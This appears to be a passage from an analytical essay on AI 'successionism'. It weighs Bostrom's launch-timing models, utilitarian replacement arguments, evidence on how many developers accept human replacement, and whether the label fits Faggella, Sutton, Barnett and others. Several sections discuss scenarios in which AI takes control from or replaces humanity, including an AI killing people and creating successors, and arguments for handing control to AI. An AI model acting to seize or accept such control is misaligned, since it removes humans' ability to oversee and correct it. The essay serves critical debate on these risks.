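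As a preference utilitarian, Barnett thinks even a universe of paperclips could have value if the beings in it wanted paperclips. Greenblatt pointed out that an AI that wanted paperclips might find it efficient to build huge numbers of enslaved AIs that wanted something else, and that future could be dreadful by Barnett's own standard.

Barnett agreed that possible futures may differ enormously in value, but said we are so bad at predicting them that we should usually decide by nearer, clearer effects. This is a better argument than the claim that AIs would do as well as us, because it doesn't depend on getting s almost exactly right. If nobody can tell how today's choices will affect the distant future, V drops out of the calculation and the threshold returns to 0.75 percent.

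But some effects last. A participant named Pablo suggested that the first generation to create AGI will have much more influence than the millionth over how much artificial sentience there is a trillion years from now. Extinction is the clearest example. It is hard to predict what people will be doing in the year 3000, but if everyone dies in 2035, we can predict that no one will be alive then.

### Risky surgery

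The stakes are large even if we ignore future generations. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom sets aside his own astronomical waste argument and asks what would be best for people who already exist. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because 170,000 people already die every day.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, which is how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

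The 97 percent figure comes from a model that offers only a choice between launching now and never launching, so it isn't Bostrom's advice. When he allows safety to improve with time, the best delay is usually a few years at most, though it is longer if the initial risk is very high and research is slow. Very fast and very slow safety research both favour an early launch, because fast research soon makes a launch safe enough and slow research isn't worth waiting for. The best delay is generally longer for people who wouldn't bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years.

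In many versions of the model, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause before releasing it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest when researchers can study the finished system, and he would use tests to decide how long to hold it back. He also warns that a pause could come too early, push the work into secret military programmes, or become a permanent ban.

Bostrom's models make waiting look more harmful than it is, at least for short delays. In them, everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, the constant rate that gives people an average of 40 more years to live. The actual rate, 170,000 deaths a day, is less than 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. Suppose a launch today has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and another year of research would lower that to 18 percent. With Bostrom's death rate, the average person has about an 80 percent chance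 of surviving through a successful launch either way. With the actual rate, waiting raises that chance to just over 81 percent. The difference matters less for long delays, because people who are now young will grow old.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines a similar question for a single laboratory. The 2026 paper compares the remaining danger of the laboratory's development work with the danger of pausing, and finds that an extra month of research makes later work safer but exposes the world to existing hazards. Its benchmark assumes that the laboratory resumes exactly where it left off. In practice, the laboratory may have more computing power by then, in which case the benchmark no longer holds.

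*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. This helps explain why the charge has force, since a developer who wants to live for a very long time can tolerate a high chance of everyone's death without any theory about worthy successors.

In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances and includes Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* in the criticism. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI could kill him before he turns 65. When Bostrom posted the paper on a forum, he warned that it leaves out factors that anyone choosing the best timeline overall would have to consider.

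One reader objected more specifically that Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely ordinary medical progress against ageing is, even though he says it could push the best launch date back considerably, perhaps by decades. If people can live much longer without superintelligence, they have less reason to risk launching it.

### Killing everyone and starting again

The result for s above 100 percent is an extreme case of an old problem for utilitarians. In 1984 the philosopher Dale Jamieson described an argument that a utilitarian can't object to painlessly killing everyone alive, provided that equally happy people replace them. Simon Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2019) gives a version called "Suboptimal Earth", in which someone can kill all humans and replace them with genetically modified creatures, brains in vats or sentient machines. Total future wellbeing would be greater, perhaps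 only slightly, so traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right.

Knutsson is defending negative utilitarianism, a rival to traditional utilitarianism. Negative utilitarians hold that we should only minimise suffering, and critics often object that this would require them to destroy the world. Knutsson, who gives positive wellbeing no moral weight, argues that traditional utilitarians cannot fairly make this objection.

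A utilitarian might reply that replacement wouldn't be so bad. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has written fondly of humanity stepping down in favour of wiser and happier beings, and asks us to imagine a starry sky in which every light is a blissful robot. But Knutsson notes that Tännsjö may have had a peaceful, gradual replacement in mind. Even if the robots were blissful, that wouldn't excuse murdering the people they replaced.

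Utilitarians can also say that killing everyone would never have the best outcome in practice, because such plans can fail disastrously and a careful, peaceful approach to AI would put less future wellbeing at risk. Knutsson finds this plausible but thinks somebody might one day trust an AI's values enough to go ahead with such a plan. An AI could both kill people and create their replacements, and building one looks much less suspicious than breeding a plague.

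Another defence comes from R. M. Hare, who thought people usually do the most good by following firm moral rules instead of calculating. Someone raised to follow such rules would refuse to kill everyone. Knutsson answers that the killing would still be right by the theory's own standard, and that it might even be best for a few people, such as a president or the head of a company, to be prepared to do it if enough wellbeing were at stake.

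Richard Ngo (2019) put Knutsson's example to the Effective Altruism Forum in *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*. In response, one commenter questioned whether personal identity matters at all, asking what would be bad about being vaporised in your sleep if a perfect copy of you appeared a millisecond later. Perhaps nothing would be, but the copy would remember your life and love your children, whereas the sentient machine in Knutsson's example only has to be slightly happier than you.

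### Rights, consent and people who don't exist yet

Most people would say that nobody may kill them to make room for someone happier. If people have a right not to be killed, a larger total of wellbeing doesn't override it, and the killing in "Suboptimal Earth" is murder. Rights are less decisive against a company that intends no deaths but runs a 2 percent risk of causing eight billion, because a right against every risk of death would forbid driving to work. Defenders of rights therefore have to say which risks people may impose on others. The size of the risk, who benefits and who agreed to it all seem relevant.

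Consent is a serious problem for Bostrom's comparison with surgery. A heart patient can refuse an operation, and its failure kills no one else, whereas superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk, including people who would refuse it. Bostrom himself observes that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want it soon, while healthy and comfortable people lose less by waiting. Any launch date would therefore force some people to take a gamble that suits others better.

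A different reply to Knutsson is based on person-affecting views, according to which, roughly, an outcome can't be worse unless it is worse for somebody. Happy machines lose nothing if nobody builds them, so their happiness can't justify killing existing people.

A person-affecting view protects us from replacement but also removes most of the case against taking risks. Unborn humans, like the future machines, don't exist yet. If they lose nothing by never being born, V is zero, and a considerable chance of death may be worth accepting for a much longer life. An opponent of AI can't consistently use a person-affecting view to dismiss the happy machines and then cite the loss of trillions of unborn humans as an objection to Barnett. Panickssery avoids this problem because she can simply prefer human descendants to artificial ones.

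### Who is discounting the living?

Barnett makes a similar accusation against advocates of pausing AI. He says many of them have told him that a pause could be worthwhile even if billions of people died early because they missed the medical advances AI would have brought. He thinks these advocates care mainly about future humans who may never exist, and not enough about people alive today. He adds that if they were concerned purely with impartial value, they would be more willing to count the value that AIs might create.

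This is a fair criticism of anyone who would hold AI back for generations to remove a tiny risk, but it doesn't apply to someone who wants a pause for the sake of people alive today. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt and suggests that even five years might reduce the risk substantially, though perhaps not enough. At 60 million deaths a year, a five-year pause would mean 300 million more deaths. To be worth it for people alive today, the pause would have to lower the chance of extinction by 3.75 percentage points.

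Someone who puts the risk at 20 percent might well expect that much improvement. Barnett can't, because he thinks alignment will probably be fairly easy and the risk is low. A ten-year pause would require a reduction in risk of 7.5 percentage points, or 12.5 using Barnett's estimate of around a billion premature deaths. Here the two sides disagree about how dangerous AI is and how quickly researchers can make it safer, and neither position requires contempt for human life.

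The calculation treats a death that AI causes as equal to a death that AI could have prevented, but many people think killing is worse than failing to save. One supporter of acceleration replied that a government that blocks AI is more like a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. The comparison would be good if the operation endangered only the patient, but the police might reasonably stop a surgeon whose mistake could kill everyone in the hospital.

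Barnett also objects that a pause would require surveillance and coercion, probably more burdensome than the controls on nuclear weapons. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that, under certain conditions, a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. Governments might then need less pressure to join one, but they would still have to enforce it on domestic companies.

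Lukas Gloor proposed a reason to pause that doesn't put humans first. Even if AIs matter as much as we do and may inherit the world, we would still want them to have peaceful instincts, good ways to detect lies and a calm start instead of a war among rival AIs, and we might need time to learn how to arrange this. If there is a 10 percent chance that AIs will replace us, and their future could be worth a trillion lives, then raising s by one percentage point is worth a billion lives on average, more than 16 times the number lost to a year's delay.

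Barnett replied that people might use a pause to entrench their own biases or the dominance of their species, while sick people kept dying. He conceded that a short pause of known length, used deliberately to improve how developers build AIs, might bring some benefits if it had no other drawbacks.

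## How many people hold these views

Critics of successionism often say that the view is common among people who build AI, or at least among the powerful ones. Most of their evidence comes from conversations, including Critch's guess that 1 to 10 percent of AI developers feel okay with causing human extinction in pursuit of other goals.

### Hundreds of colleagues

Critch based the estimate on talking to hundreds of people in the field, many of whom said that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it. If Critch talked to 300 people, 1 percent would be three people and 10 percent would be thirty. These conversations are good evidence that some developers hold such views, but weak evidence about the percentage, because Critch didn't pick people at random. The estimate could be too high, because people may raise the subject more often with someone known to worry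 about extinction, and startling opinions are easier to remember. It could also be too low, because developers who find the end of humanity acceptable have an obvious reason to keep quiet about it, and nobody knows which error is bigger.

The estimate also mixes two attitudes, since someone who would accept human extinction to achieve another goal may not think humanity deserves it. Critch also used the range of 1 to 10 percent for the share of all humans who will tolerate an economy that no longer serves people. That is a guess about future behavior, so it doesn't confirm the guess about what developers think now.

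In *Why I am not a successionist*, Panickssery worries about a "large fraction" of the AI safety community. Her impression is that many of them think an AI successor could be better than humans, but she gives no figure.

She and Critch could both be right, even though a "large fraction" sounds like far more than 10 percent. Critch was describing people who would let humanity die for the sake of something else, while she was describing people who would say yes to an excellent successor. Saying yes in a thought experiment doesn't commit anyone to acting on it. An alignment researcher who would welcome a perfect successor may work full-time to stop the imperfect ones that companies are likely to build.

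### A symposium in New York

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel, who wrote about it for Vox, met people there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that directly shape the US government's AI policy. Samuel was invited on the condition that only the keynote speakers be quoted by name.

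The guests disagreed, and not all of them called themselves successionists. Some were transhumanists, who hoped to preserve a version of humanity through longer lives, better brains and eventually uploaded minds. Others wanted descendants that would leave humanity behind. A biologist proposed asking AI how best to merge with us and then letting it control its own evolution and ours. He expected only a select group of people to survive. The company researcher who was "okay with it" if no humans survived went further.

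Samuel concluded that this is not a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. The guest list shows that several leading companies employ people interested enough to attend, but not how many of them agree. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who attended, said he wanted AI to be just a tool. Faggella told him that it was "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you", which, if true, would mean the view is rare everywhere else.

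The rule about names probably made people franker, so the researcher's remark is more likely to be his honest opinion. But it also keeps readers from knowing how senior he is or how long he had worked at the company.

People who attend an event about AI's future can also hold very different views from others who know the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey in which a Harvard audience, before the event, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5 percent on average. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2 percent. Differences in wording and date account for some of the gap, but much of it probably reflects who chose to attend.

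### Few people, well placed

For a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay on "cheerful apocalyptics", David A. Price spoke to Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who often criticises Silicon Valley. Lanier described a feeling among AI researchers that people can't be trusted on this topic because they favour humans over AI. According to Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Lanier thought that only a few people believe this but that they occupy "stations of great influence".

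The people named in the essay fit that description to different degrees. Sutton, one of the most respected researchers in the field, told Price it would be okay for humanity to go if we were really holding the universe back. But as Landymore points out, Sutton doesn't run a big technology company or design its models. Faggella has a following but no AI laboratory. Larry Page did run Google, but the evidence about him is the MIT professor Max Tegmark's recollection of an argument Page had with Musk at a birthday party ten years before the essay. Landymore's headline also goes further than the article supports, since Sutton and Faggella were not secretive and gave their opinions to a national newspaper.

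Samuel also cites effective accelerationism as evidence of influence. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos, has said that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Vox recounts that Marc Andreessen listed some of the movement's thinkers among his "patron saints". Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to his social media profile and invested in Verdon's computer company. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Verdon online that "you cannot outaccelerate me".

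This shows that rich and powerful men like the movement's enthusiasm for speed, but not that they share Verdon's indifference to whether the future is biological. Tan may simply want a return on an investment in efficient computers, and Andreessen has written that people will always be the masters of technology. Torres, a harsh critic of all of them, says Altman doesn't appear to be an AI successionist.

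Torres sees this as a reason to count more people. Torres argues that if the technologists who hope to merge with machines or upload their minds got their wish, ordinary people would soon die out, because they would use up resources and serve no purpose. Torres therefore counts Altman and Dario Amodei as pro-extinctionists, while granting that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out. This method produces a much higher count, but it assigns people a view based on where Torres thinks their hopes would lead. Someone who wants uploaded minds and ordinary families to live side by side may be naive about the result, but they don't want the families to disappear.

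### What researchers have told surveys

Surveys cover far more people than dinner-party anecdotes do, but most have not asked whether people would welcome being replaced by AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 AI researchers, each of whom received one of three versions of a question about extinction. The first asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause that outcome, and the third asked how likely AI advances were to cause it within the next 100 years.

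The 1,321 researchers who answered the first version gave a median probability of 5 percent. The average was higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave much larger figures. These figures are forecasts, and a researcher who says 5 percent may be horrified by the prospect or untroubled by it.

The wording has another drawback for this purpose because it combines extinction with disempowerment. A researcher who expects people to vote happily in 2070 to let AIs run everything might count that as severe disempowerment, or might say that nobody has lost anything they wanted to keep. Enthusiasts for succession could therefore give very low answers.

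According to Teslo's *Building an unpopular world* (2026), Anthropic's head of alignment has put the chance of human extinction above 10 percent. Someone who works at an AI company while expecting that much danger may be tolerating a large risk, but this doesn't suggest that they are content with extinction.

More recent evidence suggests that many researchers are worried. Sandle (2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition to Washington from AI company employees, warns that AI could advance faster than our ability to understand or control it. Its website lists 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist.

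These results are hard to reconcile with a claim that most developers are relaxed about losing control. They provide little evidence about a minority of 1 to 10 percent, who could easily be among the researchers who don't want to slow down. Some could even be among those who do, since Faggella's grid includes a position for people who want both a posthuman future and strict controls.

### What the public says

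In a September 2026 poll, about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Their answers, like the researchers', are forecasts. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) comes closer to measuring what people want. It reports that eight in ten American adults said the government should prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

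The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies would regard as a success. Teslo reports these results:

| Opinion | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
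| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

These answers go against control successionism, and the top row goes against Barnett's proposals for AI rights. The remaining respondents were not all in favour. On the question about work, only 20 percent welcomed a life without it and 15 percent were unsure. The questions are also about worlds that still have people in them. People who dislike the idea of living under AI rule would probably dislike human extinction even more, so public support for full replacement is likely to be low. But this is an inference, and a few people might prefer no humans to captive ones.

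### Asking about replacement directly

*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) came closer to the subject. It invited people to choose among the twelve possible futures described in Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, and to say who should be in control if superintelligence arrives. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the twelve. In "Descendants", AIs replace humans but give us a graceful exit, and we feel about them as parents feel about a child who is cleverer than they are. In "Conquerors", an AI decides that we are a threat or a nuisance and gets rid of us. The survey page covers the first 14,866 people to respond.

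The respondents had sought out a survey linked to a book about AI, so their preferences can't be taken as the public's. "Descendants" also assumes approval, because it includes our pride in the AIs, which leaves no suitable option for someone who would tolerate a peaceful exit but feel no pride. And a person's favourite future doesn't show which of the other eleven they would tolerate.

Three questions could separate people who predict replacement from people who would tolerate it and people who want it:

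1. How likely is it, from 0 to 100 percent, that by 2150 AIs will have taken humanity's place and no humans will be alive?
2. Suppose this will certainly happen unless people prevent it, and preventing it would cost nothing. Should people prevent it, should they let it happen, or do you not mind?
3. Now suppose the only way to prevent it is never to build AI more capable than today's. Should people prevent it, should they let it happen, or do you not mind?

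| Attitude | Chance of replacement | If prevention is free | If prevention means giving up better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts replacement and opposes it | High | Prevent it | Prevent it |
| Tolerates replacement | Any | Prevent it, or don't mind | Let it happen, or don't mind |
| Wants replacement | Any | Let it happen | Let it happen |

The sacrifice in the third question matters because almost anyone would save humanity if they had to give up nothing. Critch's egoist would too, but might not give up a profitable product to do it. Barnett would presumably answer "prevent it" both times, since he has said he probably wouldn't accept a much higher risk of extinction even for a cure for ageing. He would then count as an opponent of replacement, even if his critics call him a successionist.

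Faggella's answer would depend on what the AIs were like. Researchers could therefore tell a randomly chosen half of respondents that the AIs are conscious and the other half that they feel nothing. They could separately randomize whether respondents read that people choose to have no more children and the last of them die of old age, or that the AIs kill everyone. If approval fell sharply when the AIs felt nothing, that would mean respondents care what the successor is like. A sharp fall only when the AIs killed everyone would mean they mainly object to the killing.

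The sample doesn't need to be huge. If 5 percent of AI company staff want replacement, a random sample of 1,000 would usually give a figure between about 3.6 and 6.4 percent. Careless answers are a bigger problem when the number is this small. If 3 percent of respondents tick boxes at random, 1 percent of the sample, the bottom of Critch's range, will choose "let it happen" on the second question. Counting only respondents who give the same answer to the third question cuts that error to a third of one percent.

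Nonresponse would be harder to correct. If people who want replacement are half as likely as their colleagues to answer the survey, a true share of 5 percent will appear as about 2.6 percent. An outside organisation would have to run the survey anonymously so that employers could not trace the answers. It could also ask employees how many of their close colleagues have told them that they would let replacement happen, since people may be more willing to report someone else's opinion than their own.

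## Whether one label fits these positions

Such a survey would count Barnett as an opponent of replacement, yet critics often call him a successionist. They may be misusing the word, or they may be using a definition that has little to do with humans dying out. To tell which, we have to compare his and the others' statements with each definition.

### What effective accelerationists want

Effective accelerationism is the hardest position to classify, because its founder, Guillaume Verdon, states its aims in terms of physics. In the passage Kulveit quotes, Verdon bases the goal of helping matter capture and use more energy on the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation. In this theory, when an outside source of energy such as sunlight drives matter, it tends to fall into arrangements that are good at absorbing the energy and releasing it as heat.

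The passage mentions neither humans nor AI. A civilisation of ten trillion people would use a great deal of energy, but so would a galaxy of unconscious factories, and the principle gives no reason to prefer the people. Verdon's remark that the movement has no particular allegiance to biology is closer to the subject, but it expresses indifference, not a wish for anybody's death. People may still be unwilling to trust the movement with their survival.

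One of Panickssery's readers, who had followed some of these arguments, said that accelerationists such as Verdon expect AI to be sentient and would be unhappy with a future without sentience. If that is right, Verdon does want a successor to be sentient, but that condition doesn't come from thermodynamics.

### Seven positions compared

A question mark in this table means that the person's public statements conflict or leave the matter open. The last row describes Verdon, not everyone who has put "e/acc" in a social media profile.

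| | Predicts replacement? | Endorses it? | Accepts human extinction? | Requires consent? | Tests the successor's worth? | By when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faggella | Yes | Yes, by a worthy AI | Probably, in the long run (?) | Expects politics to decide (?) | Yes | No date |
| Sutton | Yes, at least in power | Yes | ? | Says change should be voluntary | No | No date, but even odds of human-level AI by 2040 |
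| Barnett | Expects AIs to gain most power while humans live on | Only a peaceful transfer of power | No | Yes, through law and trade | No | No date, but much faster growth around 2045 |
| Salib and Goldstein | No | No | No, they want to prevent it | Lawmakers would grant AI rights | No | Rights early, while AIs are weak |
| Christiano | No | Only if reasonable on reflection | ? | ? | Yes | No date |
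| Alexander | ? | On conditions | Only if people die out peacefully (?) | Rules out force | Yes | No date |
| Verdon | ? | Doesn't mind it | ? | ? | Sentience (?) | No date |

Even some of the firmer cells depend on which statement you pick. Faggella's test is demanding if a successor must be conscious and able to keep developing. But TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes a looser definition, on which a worthy successor would surpass all of humanity in capability, intelligence and ability to survive, "and (subsequently) moral value". If moral value follows from capability, any sufficiently powerful AI passes. He probably means the stricter version, since he talks about consciousness so often.

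Nobody in the table gives a date for replacement. Sutton and Barnett give dates only for technology and economic growth, and people could live alongside both for a long time. The lack of a date for replacement matters for Critch's definition, which requires extinction within our lifetimes.

### Who counts

| | Critch | Kulveit | Laine: control | Laine: experiential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faggella | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
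| Sutton | ? | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Barnett | No | ? | In part | Probably |
| Salib and Goldstein | No | No | No | No stated view |
| Christiano | No | No | Only for a good successor | Probably |
| Alexander | No | ? | Yes, if the AI is aligned | Yes, for some AIs |
| Verdon | ? | Probably | ? | Probably |

None of the seven is clearly a successionist in Critch's sense, and at most three could be. In Laine's experiential sense, six probably are. A journalist could therefore use a published definition to defend the claim that successionism has hardly any prominent supporters, or the claim that nearly everyone who thinks about the subject supports it.

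Critch was mainly describing developers who tolerate extinction for the sake of something else, and such people have little reason to write essays about it. The company researcher in New York who was okay with no humans surviving fits that description better than any of the seven, although we don't know whether that researcher expects it to happen soon.

Other writing fits Kulveit's definition more clearly. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) singles out Ginevra Lily Davis's essay *The Silicon Man*, which proposes that creating our successors might fulfil humanity's purpose. Davis writes, "Man evolved to mine the silicon." Her essay fits "heroic" far better than Barnett's writing about property law does.

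Laine's experiential definition is too broad. It comes close to including Panickssery, who wrote one of the best-known arguments against successionism, because she concedes that a universe of AIs might contain more happiness than a human one. She disagrees with successionists about what people should choose, which is not part of the definition.

In *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel adds a requirement that is missing from both tables: successionists think it is wrong even to align AIs with human values. Sutton comes fairly close to this view when he warns against keeping AIs in an inferior position. Alexander disagrees with it, because he thinks a successor worth having would take the same alignment work as an AI that people could trust.

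### Reasons to keep a single word

Critch had a practical reason for grouping such different people together. Three directors of an AI company might vote to skip a safety test for different reasons: one cares only about the share price, another thinks AIs are humanity's children, and the third thinks the outcome is settled anyway. People living near the company face the same risk whatever the directors' reasons.

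The argument works when the people under the label vote alike, and these seven might not. Suppose a government proposed a five-year halt to the most advanced AI. Barnett would oppose it, and Verdon presumably would too. Faggella's grid allows for either vote. Salib and Goldstein, whom some would call successionists for wanting AI rights, also want a means of crippling chip production in an emergency. Many other people would vote against the halt because of concerns about China or their pensions, and would have no opinion about succession.

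Separate names can also stop people from switching between claims. Kulveit accused successionists of a motte-and-bailey, in which they praise whatever replacement is likely but, when challenged, defend only the possibility of a good one. One commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* thought Kulveit had made this retreat easier by allowing that a wiser humanity might choose a handover, because successionists would say they had meant that all along and that people should start preparing. If both claims have names, readers can at least ask which one the evidence supports.

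Another reason is that people find it hard to oppose something they can't name. Readers of Kulveit's essay disagreed about whether it was wise to oppose successionism publicly. One felt bad about "essentially manufacturing ammunition" for a fight between people who worry about AI and people who want to speed it up. Another replied that survival requires winning, which requires ammunition. The second reader conceded that ignoring successionism might work if people kept finding it distasteful enough, but wouldn't bet on that.

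The spread of a newer word suggests that names do help, since it is much easier to ask a chief executive about a view that has a name. "Handoverism" is the idea that humanity will, or should, choose to give AI control of its future. Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, reports that the venture capitalist Bill Gurley introduced the word to a large audience on 16 November 2026. Nine days later, Axios reported that rival executives were attacking a view they associated with Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei then publicly denied wanting this. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI also spoke up for human control, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*. The word may not have caused all of this, since the companies' own models were alarming people at the time.

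Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's denial matches his other public statements, but argues that the companies have no workable alternative to a handover. He knows of only one plan that avoids a handover without being at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligence. If he is right, a company could sincerely oppose handoverism and still bring about a handover. This is a good reason to have separate words for the outcome and the belief.

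### Barnett and the egoist

The strongest objection to a single label is that it misleads people about particular individuals. Someone who has read only Critch, and then sees Barnett called a successionist, will conclude, wrongly on both counts, that Barnett expects everyone to die within decades and accepts it. The same mistake could harm Salib and Goldstein more, since their whole proposal is meant to keep people alive.

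Grouping people also invites guilt by association. Kulveit observes that basically all genocidal ideologies claim that history is on their side, but also thinks that a plurality of large ideologies of every kind claim this. Making the claim is therefore weak evidence that an ideology is genocidal.

The argument over Amodei has a similar weakness. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that Amodei's own writing, together with more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic, makes it reasonable to infer that he supports a handover. Amodei's writing is fair evidence about his opinions. His colleagues' statements are better evidence about the company, which also matters, than about him, since a chief executive can disagree with a co-founder.

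A label that implies extinction may also discourage people from asking what we would owe to AIs. The reader of Laine's essay who defended Faggella thought that rejecting successionism outright would leave us with bad answers to several questions, including whether sufficiently sentient AIs should have a share in the future, and asked what would happen if keeping humans in control caused enormous suffering among AIs. Someone could investigate that question and decide that humans should stay in control but treat AIs better. They are less likely to investigate it if colleagues will take the question as a sign that they want humanity gone.

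Critics of successionism don't have to discourage research on whether AIs can suffer, and Kulveit doesn't entirely. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit calls flat denials that AIs could be moral patients unsound, and expects AIs to undermine such denials by speaking up for themselves. But the essay also lists arguments for AI consciousness among the ideas from which successionism is built. Researchers who study AI suffering could reasonably wonder whether colleagues will remember the criticism of those denials or the link to successionism.

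Torres objects that the label "successionism" covers too few people. Torres distinguishes a "coexistence view", on which posthumans and ordinary humans share the world, from a "replacement view", on which posthumans take over and our species ends. Torres expects coexistence to end in replacement. On this account, a reader who hears only about successionists, whose AIs would displace us, will overlook people who hope to become posthuman themselves.

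Torres's claim that coexistence can't last is a useful warning about who else might be dangerous, but it would be a mistake to name a belief after its predicted result. Many economists think rent control causes housing shortages, but they don't name its supporters after shortages, because the supporters want cheap flats and disagree about what the policy will do. If Torres is right, people who believe in coexistence have made a terrible mistake about the future, but that doesn't mean they favour extinction.

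### Turning the complaint around

Kulveit's motte-and-bailey complaint can also apply to critics of successionism. Their modest claim is that accepting the death of everyone alive is monstrous, which almost nobody disputes. Their bold claim is that people who want AIs to own property, or who would let a trustworthy AI govern, belong to the same dangerous movement. A critic could make the bold claim in an article and then, when Barnett objects that he doesn't want anyone to die, retreat to the modest one by replying that successionism means accepting extinction, which he surely opposes too.

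Kulveit doesn't quite do this, because the essay states its broad definition openly. But the charge that successionism gives moral cover to evil is easy to accept about someone who welcomes human extinction. It needs a separate argument when applied to Barnett and his co-founders, whom the essay quotes as saying that automation is inevitable.

More often, different people make the two claims. Critch defines "successionism" in terms of human extinction, and someone else applies the word to a supporter of AI rights. Neither is being evasive, but a reader who combines the two claims will wrongly conclude that the supporter welcomes human extinction.

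The same point limits Kulveit's complaint against successionists. If Alexander says that some successor might be good, and an accelerationist says that whatever we build next will be good, the difference doesn't show that either is retreating from a bold claim to a modest one. To show that, a critic has to find the same person making both claims and using agreement with the modest one to win support for the bold one.

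### People who decline the name

Some guests at Faggella's symposium on worthy successors did not call themselves successionists. Several forum readers have also rejected the label while defending much of what critics mean by it.

One reader told Laine that they disagreed with successionism and had hoped for a thoughtful critique of it. The same reader felt no special attachment to distant human descendants and thought the stranger offering a better forest was "clearly correct". Under Laine's experiential definition, this reader is very probably a successionist. The reader wanted to go on living, so they may have taken successionists to be people who want humans gone soon.

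Another reader, discussing Panickssery's argument, twice denied being a "successorist". This reader wanted a world with lots of humans, posthumans and sentient AIs, and thought it entirely possible that people could create beings more worthy of love than humans are.

At least one person has used the term without meaning replacement. A commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* agreed that AI should not replace humanity, hoped that humanity would survive, and then wrote that "AI successionism can still preserve humanity", which is a contradiction under Critch's definition.

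These examples come from a handful of people on two or three websites, so they don't show how most people use the word. They do show that "Are you a successionist?" would be a poor survey question. People may refuse the name because they reject the view, take it to mean a narrower view, or know what others will think of them.

### A persuasive definition

In *Persuasive Definitions* (1938), the American philosopher C. L. Stevenson explained how arguments about words can be arguments about attitudes. He distinguished a word's descriptive meaning, which determines what it applies to, from its emotive meaning, the approval or disapproval it carries. A persuasive definition changes the descriptive meaning but leaves the emotive meaning largely intact, and so redirects people's feelings towards something new. The speaker may do this deliberately or without noticing.

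In Stevenson's example, people in a community admire anyone they call "cultured", meaning well read and familiar with the arts. Then somebody announces that the true meaning of culture is imaginative sensitivity. Nobody has learned a fact about culture, but if the definition catches on, people will begin to admire imaginative people, and well-read people will lose some of their standing.

Critch's original definition doesn't fit this account. "Successionism" had no settled meaning in this debate and no emotional charge for Critch to borrow, and "succession" is a fairly gentle word that suggests heirs and coronations. Critch stipulated a meaning for the word and said what it excluded. The horror people feel at the word comes from what Critch described, the death of everyone within our lifetimes, and seems appropriate.

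Once readers associate the word with mass death, a writer who applies it to AI governance or AI property rights brings that horror to a different subject. We can check for this by replacing the word with the position it describes. "Barnett is a successionist" becomes "Barnett thinks AIs should eventually have many of the rights that human adults have". Many people would object to that too, as most Americans in the Blue Rose poll did. But if the new sentence alarms a reader less, the word itself was causing some of the alarm.

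Proponents also use loaded terms, but more pleasant ones. Calling AIs our children invokes the love people feel for their sons and daughters, though AIs may turn out to be more like a corporation. "Worthy successor" is more honest, because Faggella says what would make a successor worthy. But almost nobody opposes something described as worthy, so listeners can still approve of the phrase before hearing his conditions.

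### Other vocabularies

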